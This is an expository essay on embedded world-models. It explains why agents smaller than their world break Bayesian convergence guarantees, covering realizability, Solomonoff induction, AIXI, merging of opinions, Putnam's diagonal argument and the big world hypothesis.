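# Embedded world-models: why a model of the world that is smaller than the world breaks Bayesian guarantees

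## Bayesian learning and what it guarantees

An embedded world-model is an agent's model of a world that includes the agent itself. How to build one is a problem in agent foundations, a small research field that asks what rational belief and action are in principle. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divide the problem into two parts. First, the model has to fit inside an agent much smaller than the world, so the agent's hypotheses don't include the true universe. Second, as the agent learns, it must change its beliefs in ways that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, does not describe. They write that each of these ruins theoretical guarantees. How much is lost depends on each theorem's assumptions, which differ more than this short statement suggests.

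The survey illustrates the contrast with two cartoon characters. One of them, Alexei, plays a video game. He interacts with it only by pressing buttons and seeing the pixels it displays in response. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head in full, so he is uncertain only about which one it is. Because he is not part of the game, he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as an unchanging atom.

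Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Her decisions are facts about that world, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it. Because she is only a part of the world, she cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of all of it. Bayesian reasoning starts with a large collection of possible worlds and discards those that observations contradict. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can reason when it cannot store even one valid candidate world.

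"Embedded Agency" calls agents like Alexei dualistic because they stand outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. An embedded agent, like Emmy, is a physical part of its environment. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than the environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and its parts resemble the environment's parts. These features are related. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear which inputs and outputs are the agent's own. Being smaller than the environment causes most of the problems for the theory of belief.

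### A coin of unknown bias

In these theorems, a hypothesis is a complete rule that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. "This coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, whatever came before" is a hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that "It lands heads somewhere between 50 and 75 per cent of the time" is only a partial hypothesis, because it covers a set of rules and so gives no definite probability to any sequence.

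A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a weight for each hypothesis, with the weights summing to one. Take a learner who considers just two hypotheses, a fair coin and a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, and who gives each a weight of one half. Ten flips bring seven heads and three tails. The fair coin gives that exact sequence a probability of 0.00098, the biased coin 0.00222. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, and then rescales so that the weights again sum to one:

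new weight of ν = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x)

Here x is the observed sequence, ν(x) the probability that hypothesis ν gives it, and w(ν) the prior weight of ν. The new weights form the posterior, and in the example the biased coin ends up with 0.69. The divisor ξ(x) is the Bayes mixture, the average of all the hypotheses' probabilities, each in proportion to its prior weight:

ξ(x) = sum over all ν of w(ν) · ν(x)

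The learner predicts with this mixture. Its probability of heads on the eleventh flip is 0.69 × 0.7 + 0.31 × 0.5 ≈ 0.64.

Someone with no idea what the bias might be could instead spread belief evenly over every value between 0 and 1. The sum then becomes an integral, which equals h!(N − h)!/(N + 1)! for a particular sequence with h heads in N flips. Dividing the value for that sequence plus one more head by the value for the sequence itself gives the probability of heads on the next flip, (h + 1)/(N + 2). This formula is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives one half before any flips and 8/12 after seven heads in ten flips. If the coin has a true bias, the prediction approaches it in the long run.

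That proviso is an instance of realizability, the assumption that the prior gives positive probability to the process generating the observations. The two-hypothesis learner satisfies it if the coin's true bias is 0.7. If the bias is 0.6, the prior is misspecified because it gives the true process probability zero, and updating by Bayes' rule can't raise that probability because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Laplace's learner is a borderline case. Its uniform prior gives positive probability to every interval of biases but zero to each individual bias, so strict realizability fails even for an ordinary coin, and the guarantees are slightly weaker.

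Writers on Bayesian prediction have tended to treat realizability as a mild assumption. Rathmanner and Hutter call it the only restriction on the choice of hypotheses, and advise picking the smallest class that contains the truth. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter remarks that the assumption is not a serious constraint if the class is large enough. This is reasonable for Alexei, who can always add more games to his list. Whether Emmy can do the same depends on what fits inside her.

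### A bound that holds on every sequence

One guarantee holds even if none of the hypotheses is true, and its proof takes three lines. It concerns log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A forecaster loses one bit if they gave the actual outcome a probability of one half, two bits if they gave it a quarter, and nothing if they were certain of it. Adding the losses over time corresponds to multiplying the successive probabilities, so the total loss on a sequence x is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to x as a whole.

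Now look at the mixture. It is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x)

This property is dominance. The mixture gives every sequence at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that ν gives it, and the fraction is the prior weight of ν. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides yields

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of ν + log(1/w(ν))

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a survey chapter on universal prediction, states an optimality theorem that on every finite sequence, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the pool by at most a constant. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1000, the constant is log₂ 1000, or about 9.97 bits. It doesn't grow with the number of observations, so over a million observations it averages less than 0.00001 bits per observation.

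MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of Demski and Garrabrant's discussion, explains why by treating the hypotheses as experts and the posterior weights as degrees of trust. When an expert gives the actual outcome twice the probability that the mixture gave it, the mixture loses one bit more than the expert on that step, and Bayes' rule doubles the expert's weight. But a weight cannot exceed one, so an expert that starts at 1/1000 has room for nine doublings but not ten. Once its weight is close to one, the mixture makes nearly the same predictions as the expert.

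This argument assumes nothing about where the data come from. None of the hypotheses needs to be right, there need not be any true probabilities, and an adversary may choose the sequence. But the guarantee is relative. It limits how much worse the mixture does than the best of its hypotheses, so if all of them do badly, the mixture can do badly too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis that collects many of these results, describes the extreme case. For any predictor, there is a sequence of zeros and ones in which the predictor gave each new symbol a probability of at most one half. On that sequence the predictor loses at least one bit per symbol. If the predictor is a Bayes mixture, the bound implies that a hypothesis of weight 1/1000 must have lost at least n − 10 bits over n symbols. No hypothesis with substantial weight would have done much better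 than the mixture, but the sequence may still follow a pattern that is obvious to an outsider.

The ten bits are also a net figure. Suppose an expert predicts poorly for a long stretch and its weight falls from one in a thousand to one in a trillion. By then, the mixture's total loss is about thirty bits lower than the expert's, so the mixture can later lose about forty bits more than the expert without breaking the bound. A small total excess loss therefore does not mean that the mixture's predictions are close to the expert's at any particular time.

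Laplace's rule gives no single bias positive weight, but a version of the bound still holds, with a term that grows slowly with the number of flips in place of the constant. If C is the number of sequences of N flips with h heads, a coin of fixed bias gives any one of them a probability of at most 1/C. Laplace's rule gives it the probability in the integral above, which equals 1/((N + 1)C). The rule therefore loses at most log₂(N + 1) bits more than the best fixed bias, even one chosen with hindsight. This is about 10 bits over a thousand flips and 20 over a million.

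### Bounds that need the truth among the hypotheses

Most of the famous results about Bayesian learning are stronger than this. They guarantee that the learner's probabilities will approach the true ones. Hutter derives the simplest of them from the same inequality. If a distribution μ generates the data and is also one of the hypotheses, with weight w, then the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of μ by at most log(1/w), as it would for any hypothesis with that weight. Under μ, the expected excess at each step is the KL divergence of the mixture's prediction from the true one. This is never negative, because no prediction has a lower expected log loss than the true distribution. The expected total excess is therefore a sum of non-negative terms that never exceeds log(1/w), so the terms must shrink to zero.

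In this proof, the positive weight of the true hypothesis μ gives an upper bound on the sum, by dominance, and taking the expectation under μ makes every term non-negative. If a false hypothesis replaces μ while the data still come from μ, the upper bound still holds, since it is just the relative bound, but the terms can now be positive or negative. Convergence is then no longer guaranteed, because terms of opposite sign can cancel, keeping the sum below the bound forever even if the individual terms stay large.

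For any two distributions, the KL divergence in natural logarithms is at least the sum, over all possible next symbols, of the squared difference between the two probabilities, so a ceiling on KL divergence is also a ceiling on squared error. For w = 1/1000 the ceiling is ln 1000, or about 6.9. With binary data the two symbols contribute equally, so the expected squared error in the probability of heads, summed over the whole infinite future, is at most about 3.45. The expected number of flips on which the learner's probability of heads is off by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about 345. The bound does not determine when those flips occur.

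Hutter's bounds are averages over the sequences μ might produce, and an unlucky sequence can do worse. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) limits how much worse. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error stays below ln(1/w) + 2 ln(1/δ), where error means the squared difference between the square roots of the probabilities, summed over symbols. For w = 1/1000 and 99 per cent confidence, that is about 16. μ again assigns this probability, so the confidence is only as justified as the assumption that μ is in the prior. If the hypotheses form a continuum, as with Laplace's rule, and meet some smoothness assumptions, Rathmanner and Hutter report that the bound on expected error gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. The bound is then no longer finite, but it grows so slowly that large errors become extremely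 rare.

The mathematics is simple when the true process is deterministic. Suppose the learner always guesses the more likely of two symbols. When it guesses wrong, the mixture gave the actual symbol a probability of at most one half, while the true hypothesis gave it a probability of one, so the true hypothesis at least doubles its weight with every mistake. If that weight starts at 1/1000, it can double only nine times without exceeding 1, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

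Good predictions can also lead to good decisions. Hutter considers a forecaster who picks an action at each step and incurs a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the action and the next symbol. If someone who knows μ expects to lose 10,000 in total, a learner with w = 1/1000 who minimises expected loss under the mixture expects to lose at most about 533 more. The ratio of the two losses tends to one as they grow. The theorem assumes that the actions do not influence the environment. This may be harmless for a weather forecaster, but it removes most of what makes acting difficult for an agent in the ordinary sense. The results for agents whose actions affect the environment are quite different.

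### Merging of opinions

Squared-error bounds of this kind concern the next observation, but other theorems cover the whole future at once. According to *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007), the idea that forecasters with different starting points converge as evidence accumulates goes back at least to Bruno de Finetti in 1937, and it became popular among Bayesians because it lends some objectivity to probabilities that are otherwise personal opinion. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the first general theorem in 1962.

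They measure disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasters give to the same event. The events include claims about the infinite future, such as "more than half of all remaining flips will land heads" or "no raven that anyone ever observes will be white". The theorem's one condition is absolute continuity, which means that every event to which the learner gives probability zero must also have probability zero under the true process. If that holds, the total variation distance between the learner's predictions and the true ones goes to zero with probability one under the true process.

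A learner can give every finite sequence a positive probability, and so rule out no observation, yet still fail this condition. Leike shows this with a learner who is certain that a coin has a 1/3 chance of heads when the true chance is 2/3. Both the learner and the true process give every finite sequence of flips a positive probability. But the learner gives probability one to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is at most one half, while the true process gives it probability zero. However many flips the learner sees, its predictions will not approach the true probabilities.

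Realizability is enough for the theorem. If the true process has weight w in the mixture, the mixture gives each event at least w times its true probability. This property, dominance, implies absolute continuity, which means that the mixture gives zero probability only to events that have zero probability under the true process. The theorem needs only absolute continuity, which is slightly weaker than dominance. Leike's example is a process that gives heads a 2/3 chance until the first tails and behaves like a fair coin from then on. A learner who is certain that the coin is fair underestimates the probability of n heads in a row by a factor of (3/4)ⁿ. Dominance fails because this factor approaches zero as n grows. Absolute continuity still holds, because the run of heads ends with probability one and the learner's predictions are exactly right from then on. *Merging and testing opinions*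 (2014) calls absolute continuity essentially necessary for merging. Leike also cites a converse theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, which shows that absolute continuity must hold if the learner merges with the true process in this strong sense and the true process gives a positive probability to every finite sequence that the learner does.

The proof uses the ratio of the probability that the true process gave to the data so far to the probability that the learner gave. Under the learner's probabilities, this ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. A non-negative martingale converges to a limit with probability one. Once the ratio has settled near its limit, further observations hardly change it, so the true process and the learner give nearly the same probabilities to what comes next. So far, this convergence is certain only under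 the learner's probabilities. Absolute continuity extends it to the true process, because any set of sequences to which the learner gives probability zero must also have probability zero under the true process. It also ensures that the limit of the ratio accounts for all of the true process's probability.

Laplace's rule is a case the theorem does not cover. If the coin's bias is exactly r, the long-run frequency of heads equals r with probability one, but a learner with a uniform prior gives that event probability zero, both before the first flip and after any number of flips. The learner's forecast of the next flip still converges to r. No other prior would solve this for every possible coin, since Leike reports a proof by Daniil Ryabko that no single learner merges in the strong sense with all of them.

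Two such learners do, however, merge with each other. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of two people who have different priors over the bias but agree about which events have probability zero. They end up giving nearly equal probabilities to every event about the future flips. *Merging and testing opinions* distinguishes two readings of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, one about agreement between learners with compatible opinions and one about the accuracy of a single learner. Agreement is much easier to get, because it requires only that the opinions be compatible with each other. Bayesians who share a misspecified prior will agree closely even if their predictions are inaccurate.

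*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) argues that the theorem, on its Bayesian interpretation, describes a forecaster's belief that her predictions and another forecaster's will converge, and has no consequences for the world unless someone's beliefs are true. The paper replaces the true process with a gambler, who follows an explicit betting strategy. Unless the two forecasters' predictions converge, the strategy makes money against at least one of them and so discredits that forecaster. This version applies to actual events without requiring a true hypothesis, but its guarantee is still relative. If the strategy discredits neither forecaster, their predictions must converge, but nothing follows about a forecaster on her own.

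### Convergence of the posterior

A similar theorem holds for the weights. Before the next flip, the learner's expectation of any hypothesis's new weight equals its present weight, because if she expected it to rise, she should have raised it already. Posterior weights are therefore martingales under her own beliefs, and since they stay between 0 and 1, she is certain that they will converge. As Leike sets out the argument, this first step assumes nothing about the true process. To conclude that the weights really will converge, the proof needs the true process to give probability zero to the sequences on which they don't, which follows from the mixture dominating the true process. If the truth is not in the prior, the data may form a sequence to which the learner gave probability zero, and the posterior can oscillate forever.

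Even with realizability, the posterior need not settle on the truth. Suppose one hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the other is that it has a 0.6 chance of heads on the first flip and is fair afterwards. The first flip shifts the weights a little and later flips don't shift them at all, so both hypotheses keep substantial weight forever. This does no harm to forecasting, because their predictions are identical after the first flip. Rathmanner and Hutter remark that identifying the correct distribution is an unnecessary intermediate step if the goal is good predictions. But the remaining uncertainty matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which hypothesis is true, perhaps because the two hypotheses differ about something the learner never observes.

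### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

Since so much hangs on what the prior contains, an obvious strategy is to put everything into it. Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to do so in 1964. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and give it a random program by flipping a fair coin for every bit. The probability that the output begins with the sequence x is the Solomonoff prior's probability of x. A particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so short programs count for more. Leike cites a proof that the construction amounts to a Bayes mixture in which a process whose shortest program has k bits gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ᵏ. (Some programs stop producing output at some point, so the probabilities of the possible continuations sum to slightly less than one. The inequalities survive this.)

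On any sequence, the relative bound limits how many more bits the Solomonoff mixture can lose than any computable predictor. The limit is the length in bits of the predictor's shortest program, up to a constant that depends on the choice of machine. A predictor whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long can therefore get ahead by at most about 1,000 bits in total.

AIXI is Hutter's idealised agent, which uses a prior of this kind to choose actions. At every step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI considers as possible environments all programs that would have produced the observations and rewards so far in response to its actions so far, and it weights a program of k bits by 2⁻ᵏ. It then looks ahead to a fixed horizon and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaging over what the environment might return and assuming that it will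 take the best available action at each future step. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist. Like Alexei, AIXI is separate from its environment. Its policy stays fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it, much as nothing in a video game can rewrite the player.

Sterkenburg distinguishes two guarantees, only one of which assumes a computable world, though a common complaint is that both do. The first is reliability, which means that if a computable process generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities. This is a realizability result, and it does restrict the world. The second is optimality, which means that the mixture predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, whatever the data. This restricts only the competing predictors, which must follow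 some algorithm. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who observed that nature, as far as he knew, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". MIRI makes the same argument about AIXI, whose use of a prior over computations need not express a belief that the world is a computation.

No program describes a coin whose bias r is an incomputable number, so the coin is missing from the prior and realizability fails. Leike shows that the Solomonoff mixture does not merge with this coin in the Blackwell–Dubins sense. The mixture still predicts the flips well, because the prior contains computable biases as close to r as one likes. If r is near one half, a hypothesis whose bias is off by 0.001 loses only about three bits per million flips more than the true coin, and the mixture loses at most a fixed number of bits more than that hypothesis. For longer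 sequences, the mixture can be compared with a closer approximation that has a longer program, so its average excess loss per flip falls towards zero. Its forecasts of the next flip end up close to r except on a vanishing fraction of flips.

The learner in this construction cannot be computable. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Because the predictor is computable, so is the sequence. The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol, while a predictor that uses the program generating the sequence loses nothing. So a predictor that keeps up with every computable predictor is not computable, and if only computable predictors count as possible methods, the optimal predictor is not one of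 them.

The choice of machine shifts the bound only by a constant, but Leike notes that the constant can be large enough to prevent any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) combines this problem with incomputability. Without a principled way to choose the machine, early predictions depend on an arbitrary choice. The prior's long-run behaviour might make up for this, but the prior is incomputable, and no computable approximation shares that behaviour.

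Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI as a model of agency because of its size relative to the environments it considers. AIXI is a more powerful kind of thing than those environments, and it can represent all of them because it is not in any of them. They accept idealisations that nobody can run, as long as these explain something about agents that do run. The bound on AIXI's loss also covers only its predictions, and MIRI notes that the existing optimality results for its actions assume realizability again.

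## Whether an agent inside the world can hold a true model of it

The convergence theorems assume that the true process is among the learner's hypotheses, or nearly so. Demski and Garrabrant hold that an agent inside the world cannot meet this condition, because it is smaller than the world. Two other arguments lead to the same conclusion, one based on the world's ability to react to the agent's predictions and the other on the computation those predictions require. All three arguments need premises beyond the fact that the agent is part of the world, and those premises do not hold in every world.

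### Size

A part of the world has fewer possible states than the whole. If a ten-bit agent is part of a twenty-bit world, the agent has 1,024 possible states and the world has 1,048,576, so each agent state has to stand for 1,024 world states on average. The agent can't keep an exact record of the world, because that would need a different agent state for every world state.

Including the agent in the record makes the problem worse. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a fully detailed model of the environment would include a fully detailed model of the agent, which alone would be as big as the agent. In the example, this self-model takes up all ten of the agent's bits and leaves none for the other ten bits of the world.

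This reasoning is valid, but it concerns a record of the world's present state. A Bayesian hypothesis is a rule that assigns probabilities to observations, and a rule can be far shorter than the thing it describes. Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of squares, each either live or dead. At every step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. Those two rules are the grid's complete physics. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so it could contain an agent that stores both rules and, if the grid started from a simple pattern, that pattern too. Demski and Garrabrant concede that a small agent might know the true physics and initial conditions but work out their consequences only roughly.

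The agent can also include itself in its model. A program can contain a complete copy of its own code, using a trick called quining. An English version is the instruction *Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows it prints the instruction itself. The quoted half supplies the text for both halves, so there is no infinite regress. Demski and Garrabrant use quining in an example where an agent's program and a universe's program refer to each other.

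"Smaller" is also ambiguous. A part always has fewer states than the whole, but its shortest description can be longer. For example, a program of a few lines can list all strings of zeros and ones in order of length. Fewer than one in 500,000 of the million-bit strings on that list can be described in a way that saves 20 bits or more, so nearly all of them take far longer to describe than the whole list. An agent could likewise be more complex than the universe around it. This helps the agent less than it seems to, because its hypothesis has to predict what this particular agent will observe and so must also specify where in the universe the agent is. In the list example, specifying a particular million-bit string takes about a million bits.

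The size argument is easier to defend if it counts the space an agent needs to use a hypothesis as well as the space needed to write it down. To update, a Bayesian agent needs the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observations. Without it, as Demski and Garrabrant note, the agent doesn't know how much credit the hypothesis deserves. In the Game of Life, the state of a square one step ahead depends on nine squares, two steps ahead on 25, and a thousand steps ahead on a block of 2,001 by 2,001, or just over four million. Some patterns allow a shortcut, but no shortcut works for all of them because the grid can carry out any computation. An agent that knows the law but lacks the space to run it therefore can't weigh the true hypothesis against its rivals.

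*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) precisely relates the size of a predictor to the size of what it can learn. Legg measures both by the length of the shortest program, and a predictor counts as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. A predictor that always outputs zero learns every sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, however complicated the opening stretch, so a predictor can be much simpler than a sequence it learns. But a predictor that learns *every* sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more, even with unlimited time, memory and data. An agent with a million-bit program may therefore learn some worlds that take ten million bits to describe, but never learn others that take barely more than a million.

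Legg describes a predictor that nearly reaches this limit, needing only slightly more than n bits to learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It has built into it the number of programs up to n bits long that never stop producing output, and no general procedure can compute that number. His theorem allows such a predictor but does not show how to find it.

### Worlds that contradict the predictor

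Legg's lower limit rests on the construction in Putnam's 1963 argument that the best predictor is not computable. Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* sets out two conditions that Putnam placed on such a formula. First, if the observations follow a computable pattern, the probability that the pattern continues must eventually rise above one half and stay there. Second, it must be possible to compute how many further confirming observations will bring this about. No formula can satisfy both conditions. Later versions of the argument replace the second condition with the simpler and stronger one that the formula itself be computable.

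An adversary can easily defeat a learner that uses Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(N + 2) after h heads in N flips. The adversary knows the rule and always shows the side the learner considers less likely, choosing heads if there is a tie. Before the first flip the probability of heads is 1/2, so the adversary shows heads. The probability rises to 2/3, so the adversary shows tails. This returns it to 1/2, and the adversary shows heads again. The probability is then 3/5, so the next flip is tails. The sequence keeps alternating between heads and tails forever.

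The learner assigns the actual outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, never more than one half. Most people would spot the pattern within a dozen flips, but over 100 flips the learner loses about 103 bits, three more than someone who ignored the data and assigned one half every time.

Suppose the learner's designer notices the alternating pattern too and gives it half the prior weight, leaving the other half to Laplace's rule. The new learner gives heads a probability of 3/4 on the first flip. The adversary therefore shows tails, which refutes the alternating pattern, and continues with heads, heads, tails, heads, tails. The learner again never gives the actual outcome a probability above one half.

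Adding hypotheses to the pool cannot fix this as long as the resulting mixture is computable. The mixture loses at least one bit on every symbol of its own adversarial sequence, so by the relative bound no hypothesis with positive weight can predict that sequence with certainty. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* states the general result that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, so for any learner with such a prior, realizability fails in some possible world.

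Producing the adversarial sequence takes some computing power, because the adversary generally has to run the predictor. Legg observes that the adversary needs only slightly more time and a slightly longer program than the predictor, since all it adds is reversing one bit. Against Laplace's rule, the adversary can simply alternate between 0 and 1, which takes very little computation. A broader pool of hypotheses leaves less room for such shortcuts. For example, a mixture could include every program up to 20 bits long that produces each symbol within one second. There are about two million such programs, so running them one after another can take 24 days per symbol. Because they all have positive weight, none of them can produce the mixture's adversarial sequence. A world that produces it must therefore have a program longer than 20 bits or need more than a second per symbol.

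Putnam thought that scientific practice could do what Carnap's formula could not. He described a method that accepts the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits the data so far, and so learns any computable pattern that somebody eventually proposes. Sterkenburg replies that this leaves the two approaches in the same position. If a computable rule generates the proposals, the complete method is a computable predictor, so it too has an adversarial sequence. If the source of proposals is left open, a Bayesian can leave the source of new hypotheses open as well. The Solomonoff prior satisfies Putnam's first condition, but only by being incomputable, which violates the second. A computer can calculate a series of approximations that converges to the prior's predictions, but no general procedure can determine when they are close. An agent that runs inside a computable world can't satisfy the first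 condition this way.

Carnap objected that the patterns were artificial. He would consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of the ones just before it. He remarked that "no physicist would seriously consider" Putnam's example, a law that puts red at the prime-numbered positions. Putnam answered that existing scientific methods could establish the law, and that a reconstruction of those methods should be able to do the same. A sequence that depends on a forecaster's own probabilities looks even more artificial, because few natural processes are affected by forecasts.

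For an embedded agent, however, this situation can arise in an ordinary way. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of the final route of a road that is still under construction. The construction team will see the map and build the road to disprove it. If the map shows the road going east of the hill, they build it to the west, and vice versa. If the route didn't depend on the map, an accurate map would exist. But because the map is part of the world, different maps produce different worlds, and no map matches the world it produces.

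The builders only have to look at the map, so they don't need to be better at computing than the mapmaker. An adversary outside a dualistic agent would have to reconstruct the agent's reasoning, which is why the adversarial world needed so much computing power. An embedded agent reasons inside the world, where others may be able to read the result. The agent then does most of the computation that an adversary would otherwise have to do.

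The mapmaker may also understand the builders perfectly. "They will take whichever route the map doesn't show" is true and easily fits in her head, but any map she drew from it would be wrong. Players in a game who try to predict each other face a similar difficulty. The mapmaker avoids it if she keeps the map to herself or if the builders decide to follow it. The argument therefore needs a world where the agent's predictions influence what it predicts, and where that influence works against them. Many agents meet the first condition, since anyone who acts on a prediction reveals something about it, but whether the second is met depends on who or what is reacting.

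### The cost of a hypothesis

The argument from limited computation requires no adversary. To apply Bayes' rule exactly, an agent must itself compute the probability of the observations under each hypothesis, so no hypothesis can take more computation to evaluate than the agent has. If it evaluates a thousand hypotheses separately, each gets on average a thousandth of that computation. A world that contains the agent carries out all of the agent's computations and many others. Running that world takes more computation than the agent has, so the world can't be one of the hypotheses it evaluates. Some researchers call this limit irreflexivity.

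It is doubtful that predicting what the agent will observe takes too much computation just because simulating the whole world does. No computer could simulate every atom in a striking clock, but an agent that hears only the strikes can predict them from the rule that one set comes every hour. The argument rules out a true model only if the agent's observations depend on long computations that have no shortcuts. Such observations can arise from the agent's own future decisions, because what it observes later usually depends on what it does, and from other agents of similar ability.

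One can also deny that a learner must simulate its hypotheses to learn. Suppose a machine takes in a network of points and lines and prints a number. Under one hypothesis, the number is the fewest colours needed to colour the points so that no two linked points match, and under the other, it is the negative of that number. Nobody knows a fast way to compute this number for large networks, but the learner can tell which hypothesis to keep from the sign of a single printed number, without computing the number itself.

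The example shows that identifying a rule can take much less computation than running it. But the learner still can't predict the next number, only its sign, so it doesn't get what the convergence theorems guarantee. It also reached its conclusion by elimination, without checking that the printed number was the right one. If the machine had been printing positive numbers at random, the learner would have kept the first hypothesis just as confidently. Elimination is safe only if one of the two hypotheses is true, which is the realizability assumption.

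Cases like this are rare, because somebody had to know enough about the machine to reduce the possibilities to two. People build learners mostly for situations where they know too little to do that, or where writing down what they know would take too much work, so the pool of hypotheses has to be broad and mostly uninformative. It would be surprising if anyone could specify a pool of that kind that was feasible to learn and also contained an exact description of the universe. This is a judgement about plausibility, whereas Putnam's argument is a theorem.

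### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is a similar idea from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. The hypothesis is that the world is bigger than the agent. The agent may therefore lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution to its problem. If so, it should keep adjusting an approximate solution to fit its current experience, an approach called tracking.

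Earlier attempts to formalise this imposed an explicit limit on the agent, for example on its memory, computing time, energy use or the amount of information it could retain. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to enforce, and that they make it harder to study what larger agents can do. The researchers instead try to derive the limit from embeddedness, by having the environment simulate the agent.

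Lewandowski and colleagues model the environment as an infinite collection of cells, each holding a symbol from a finite alphabet, with only finitely many cells non-blank at any time. The environment must be able to carry out any computation, and every cell must follow the same local rule, under which its next symbol depends only on a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life meets both conditions, which proves that such environments exist. An agent is a finite set of cells, some for input, some for output and some for its internal state. The same local rule that updates the rest of the environment also turns the agent's inputs into outputs and updates its internal state.

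Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if, over some number of steps, this agent's internal state depends only on itself and the agent's input cells, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observed environment. From the inside, it then looks like an ordinary reinforcement learner. So a well-defined boundary between agent and environment, which Demski and Garrabrant treat as a mark of dualistic agents, can arise inside a single physical system. The agent is still finite. If its internal state consists of ten binary cells, it has 1,024 possible states, so without outside input it must repeat one within 1,024 steps and then cycle. It can't produce a pattern with a longer period by itself, while the environment as a whole has no such limit.

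Two further restrictions follow from the construction. An agent needs some minimum number of cells, so it can't observe the environment at the finest scale. The environment may also need many steps to simulate one step of the agent, in which case the agent is always slower than its surroundings. These restrictions apply to an agent of any size. They imply that the agent can't realise some behaviours, but it may still be able to predict the particular inputs it receives.

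To capture what an agent in this position should do, Lewandowski and colleagues propose a quantity called interactivity. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. The agent's behaviour is its sequence of inputs and outputs, and

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

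An agent that outputs only zeros scores close to zero, because its future is simple with or without the past. An agent that outputs coin flips also scores close to zero, because the past doesn't help predict them. A high score requires a future that is complicated on its own but predictable from the past. An agent that spends 1,000 steps repeating a random 1,000-bit string it has already produced scores nearly 1,000 bits.

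Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest score an agent can achieve lies between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, give or take a constant. The upper limit depends on the agent generating its own behaviour, so that the behaviour can't be more complex than the agent. But their definition of behaviour includes inputs, which the agent doesn't generate. A tiny agent that received the same random million-bit broadcast twice would seem to score about a million bits the second time, whatever its capacity. Until someone resolves this problem, the upper limit is most convincing for agents that observe only their own actions.

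No program can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction error instead in their experiments. They freeze a copy of the agent's predictor, let another copy go on learning, and run both over the same stretch of future behaviour. The score is the frozen copy's error minus the learning copy's error. An agent scores well if its behaviour is new enough that its current predictor gets it wrong, but regular enough for the predictor to learn. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that an agent seeking interactivity is never optimal once it stops learning, which follows almost directly from the definition of the score. This gives no reason for an agent with a different goal, such as low log loss in a world that never changes, to go on learning forever. They describe their thesis linking interactivity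 and adaptability as speculative.

The experiments have no external environment. At each step, a neural network takes the agent's previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and produces the next action. A linear predictor forecasts the agent's future actions, and the network trains to maximise the score. Some networks had ReLU units, a standard non-linear component, while others had the same layered design but only linear operations. The ReLU networks' scores collapsed, and their actions showed no predictable structure. The linear networks kept their scores up by producing something like a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor can follow for a short while and one that keeps learning can follow indefinitely. Making the linear networks deeper raised their scores a great deal, and making them wider raised their scores slightly.

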